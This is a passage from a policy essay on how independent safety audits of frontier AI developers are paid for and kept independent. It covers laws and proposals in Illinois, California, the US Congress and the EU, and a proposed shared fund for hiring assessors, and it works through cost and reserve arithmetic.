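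The Italian auditors serve for three years, which gives them time to learn how a town works. AI auditors also need time with a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better where auditors have a lot to learn. But auditors could also become too close to the client. Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. A fixed term of several years without reappointment would give an AI auditor time to learn while removing the hope of renewal. The share of Italian auditors who won a second term fell from 57% before the reform to 1% afterwards.

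## Laws and proposals for funding AI audits

Under the first laws on AI audits, developers choose and pay their own auditors, which the factories in the Gujarat trial could not do. The laws forbid fees that depend on what the auditor finds, but a developer can still hire the auditor it prefers and replace it a year later.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, and members of Congress have proposed a federal requirement called the FRONTIER Act. The European Union's Code of Practice covers outside tests of the most advanced models. Six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

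| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Independence rules | If there is no audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with over $500m in yearly revenue, every year from 2028 | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result | Fine of up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Any company that wants an audit | The state approves auditors; the fee can't depend on the result | No penalty |
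| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The company under audit | No ties that would impair judgement; no auditing one's own work | No penalty under this law |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, for their riskiest models (an outside evaluation, not a full audit) | The developer | Evaluators must be qualified and independent | The developer needs an exception or another way to show that it complies with EU law |
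| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (proposed) | Developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | The developer | As in Illinois | Fine of up to $1m a day; a court can order compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years | The developer hires a verifier with a government licence | The verifier must show independence from the AI industry | No duty until a licensed verifier has room for a client |
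| White House accord | The companies that signed | No binding rule | No binding rule | No legal penalty |

None of these measures automatically stops a developer from releasing a model without an audit. In that sense they are all fail-open.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The large developers among them must each publish a "frontier AI framework", a written policy on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

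From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has met its duties under this part of the law, including following its own framework. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require that documents be read on the developer's premises. The auditor's report covers any departures from the rules, the company's internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

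The audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework commits the company to 50 tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the company ran all 50 without considering whether 50 was enough. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum number or difficulty of tests. A developer must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the law doesn't require it to involve any.

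The fine alone is a weak reason to buy a thorough audit. The maximum first fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law covers and could be less than the price of the audit. In a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, the researchers Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that a large company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million for assessments, which they compare with the audit fees of the biggest listed companies. If an AI audit cost $10 million, a developer that skipped it would save $9 million after paying the maximum first fine. The real price may be much lower, since the Illinois audit mostly checks compliance. The state could probably also fine the developer for failing to publish a report, and customers would notice.

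Illinois is stricter about paying for its own officials. From January 2027, a large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate one of these models in the state. The fee is the developer's "pro rata share" of what the state spends on running the law, plus any deficit from earlier years. This levy is well protected against a bad estimate because a shortfall in one year is added to the next year's bills. The law doesn't define "pro rata", so the shares could be equal or depend on size. The money pays for the state's work, and none of it goes to auditors.

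A developer must pay the state's fee to be allowed to operate in Illinois, but faces only a fine for a missing audit. Even the fee rule has a modest penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement, or $365,000 a year, on top of the money owed.

### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws regulate people who sell audits but do not require frontier developers to buy one. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving "independent verification organisations". The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations take payment from the companies they assess "at reasonable market rates". They must report each year on any funding changes that affect their independence.

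*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments. That reasonably describes the approval system, but Illinois is the state that guarantees auditors customers. California's gentler incentive is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case. Some companies will buy an audit for that protection and will want a favourable result.

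AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI rules. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit firm can't assign someone to an audit if they had an important role in the audited work as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

The rule is weaker for auditors who want to join the company they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. AI companies pay much better than most evaluators, so the prospect of a job there could influence an auditor even if the audit fee is fixed.

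Auditors pay for the register through yearly fees, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running it. A state agency estimated that the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. If 20 auditors had to cover all of that, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would drive away small non-profits. With 500 auditors, the fee would be $10,000 to $20,000. The register isn't limited to auditors of the most advanced models, so the number of auditors may be closer to 500, and the final version of the bill may cost less.

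The fees go into a separate fund, but the agency can spend them only after the legislature appropriates the money. Budget disputes can therefore hold up money that auditors have already paid, as happened with the FDA's fees in 2013.

### A federal proposal with licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than either state. It came from a wider federal AI bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the new bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill still in House committees in September. It will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

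The bill would require a yearly audit much like the Illinois one, with a far heavier penalty. Each day without the audit would count as a separate violation, so the maximum fine for a missing audit would reach $365 million after a year, more than nearly any audit would cost.

The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough and whether they follow them. The verifier would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, giving the developer less opportunity to negotiate over the wording than an audit firm has under the accounting regulator's private draft process.

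The standard is difficult to apply. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects $20 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance, so a verifier has room to choose the estimate its client would prefer.

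To counter this pressure, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Like Gujarat's accuracy payments, this gives the verifier a reason to avoid lenient reports. But Gujarat repeated a fifth of the measurements within weeks, whereas a bad judgement about catastrophic risk might go unnoticed for years.

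A licensed verifier would also have to disclose its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Very few companies would meet the threshold of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If those companies also pay the verifier, two or three of them could provide most of its income, and the government would have to decide whether the verifier still counts as independent.

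The government could delay the duty to hire a verifier, which would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that has room for a client. A licensing office that was short of staff, or told to go slowly, could postpone the duty by issuing no licences. The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, which would expose licensing to the same political pressure as the department's AI testing centre. The bill would charge large developers a registration fee, but this is meant to cover only the cost of the register.

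OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Others in the industry are less supportive. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier, broader draft.

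### Voluntary commitments

The EU's Code of Practice sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a ready way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the code's safety process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means developers can skip outside evaluation because a lack of funding has left too few evaluators.

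The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force, so a company that signed it could hire a lenient auditor or none at all, and the government could not fine it for doing so.

The promises to host evaluators inside companies are more specific. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations followed in November. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI pays, how long the arrangements last or who makes the final decision on publication.

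Contract terms determine how freely an embedded evaluator can criticize the developer. If a company pays a team $5 million for one year, the team will be hoping for a renewal when it writes its report. A three-year contract that the company can't end early would at least delay that problem. METR and other evaluators that refuse company money would need donors to pay for staff who work inside a developer. The right to publish matters just as much, because a developer that can veto a report can keep damaging findings private.

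### Four levels of assurance

AI audits can differ widely in cost and in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know which kind of audit they are reading.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice; the suggested starting point for all frontier AI |
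| 2 | Risks across the company, using more private information and relying less on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | A fuller picture of the company's systems and processes, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At level 1, an auditor might test a model the company supplies and accept its word that customers get the same version. At level 2, the auditor would want to see release records and question the staff who made the release. At level 4, it would have to rule out that those records were false. Each higher level takes more time and access, so a budget that pays for a good level 1 audit will not cover one at level 2.

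None of the American measures specifies a level. The Illinois audit has features of level 2, including access to private documents and a review of internal controls, but a developer could still choose the auditor that promises to do the least. If each report stated its level on the front, readers could at least recognise a less thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They "urgently" want people to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

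One proposal would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting regulator, to oversee the whole system. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has no such body, and its fines apply to developers, so a poor auditor risks only its reputation. Meanwhile, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality.

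Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could receive more work if these recommendations were adopted. The proposal for an inspector of auditors is more credible because it would add a check on those same organisations.

### A fund that hires the assessors

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial money. Assessors would have to rotate to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

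Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The researchers apply this rate to companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, which gives their range of about $10 million to $50 million each.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together had about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* by Tom's Hardware (2026). At 0.05%, the fund would receive:

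- 2025: $410 billion × 0.0005 = $205 million
- 2026: $725 billion × 0.0005 ≈ $363 million

These totals are higher than the plan would raise from the four companies, because they count spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary computing, while the plan counts only spending on general-purpose AI. If half of the spending qualified, the fund would receive about $103 million and $181 million. Even the lowest of these sums is about ten times the US testing centre's yearly appropriation.

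Capital spending is also an awkward measure of who should pay. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own few data centres, so it would contribute little while the cloud company contributed a lot. The FRONTIER Act has a better measure, which counts everything a company spends on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it in its accounts, so it would include rented computing. A developer at the bill's upper threshold, with $10 billion of such spending over three years, would owe an average of about $1.7 million a year at the same rate.

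### Keeping the income steady

A contribution tied to spending rises and falls with the industry. In a slump, the outside fund would shrink, and developers might cut their own safety work at the same time. Charging the rate on a three-year average of spending would make the fund's decline more gradual.

The table uses the spending figures for 2025 and 2026 and the assumption that spending stays at $725 billion in 2027 and halves in 2028. The average covers the current year and the two before it.

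| Year | Capital spending | Contribution on one year's spending | Contribution on the three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $725bn | $363m | $310m |
| 2028 | $363bn | $181m | $302m |
| 2029 | $363bn | $181m | $242m |
| 2030 | $363bn | $181m | $181m |

With averaging, the fund's income falls by 3% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 25% in 2030, instead of halving in 2028. This gives managers two years to reduce their plans without sudden layoffs. But the fund also receives less during a boom. In 2027, when developers may be releasing more models than ever, the averaged contribution is $53 million lower than the simple one.

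The accounting levy avoids most of this problem by setting the budget first and using a formula only to divide it. If an AI fund needed $205 million and one company accounted for 30% of the group's spending, that company would owe $61.5 million whether the industry was growing or shrinking. The difficult part is then setting the budget each year, and somebody must have the power to do that.

A reserve protects against a different danger, which is that the money arrives late or stops for a while. The calculation is simple:

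Reserve = yearly cost × months without income ÷ 12

A programme that costs $20 million a year needs $10 million in reserve to keep running at full strength through a six-month funding gap. The FDA's minimum of ten weeks would be about $3.8 million for the same programme. To build up $10 million over five years, the programme would have to raise $22 million a year and spend $20 million.

A cheaper reserve could cover only staff pay. If pay makes up 60% of costs, $6 million would keep everyone employed for six months, but expensive tests would stop and the team would miss any models released in that time. A reserve works only if the programme can carry unspent money into the next year, which many government programmes can't do without special permission from the legislature.

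### Objections and replies

Size thresholds largely spare small firms the direct cost of compulsory audits, which critics worry will fall on them. But if each company above the threshold buys its own audit, the smallest of them spend the largest share of their revenue on it. A $10 million audit would take 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% from one that earns $50 billion. A contribution in proportion to spending avoids this disparity. Large developers could pass the contribution on to the small businesses that use their models, but if prices rose by the full 0.05%, a customer with a $10,000 yearly bill would pay $5 more. Small auditors have more reason to worry, because registration fees and security requirements could keep them out of the market.

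Industry control of the fund is harder to rule out. Koivula and Tlaie's independent administrator would prevent a developer from choosing its own assessor. But while contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. If one company supplied 30% of a $363 million fund, its departure would cost the fund $109 million, and the managers would know that when they chose its assessor. A law making contributions compulsory would solve this, but it would also give power to whoever appoints the managers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission's control of the accounting regulator shows. Fixed terms for managers and published rules for choosing assessors would limit that power but not remove it.

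There may also be too few competent auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence that audited accounts do. The Chamber has a point about standards. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI has few that everyone accepts. Still, those standards probably won't mature if nobody pays for audits in the meantime.

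The laws partly allow for the shortage. Illinois gives developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier subcontract work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it, so an organisation strong in cybersecurity could hire another for biology. California lets licensed accountants meet its independence rules by following those of their own profession. That could bring in experienced firms quickly, though they may know little about AI and may already sell other services to the developers.

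Money alone would not fix the shortage either. At $500,000 a post, the rough rate in the US testing centre's budget request, $205 million would pay for 410 people, while METR lists only 25 technical staff. A new fund that tried to spend all its income at once would mostly bid up salaries for the same few specialists. It would do better to start small, train people and put the rest into its reserve.

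Developers also complain that several governments could demand the same tests. The American laws address part of this problem. If a federal law requires equivalent audits, Illinois can accept compliance with it in place of its own requirement, but no such federal law exists yet. California's agency must try to accept reports that companies have prepared for similar rules elsewhere.

Some repeat testing is worth paying for, because a second team that reruns a test for dangerous behaviour may catch what the first team missed. Filling in the same compliance form for two governments produces no new information. A fund could pay for one shared compliance audit and spend the savings on repeating a sample of the technical tests.
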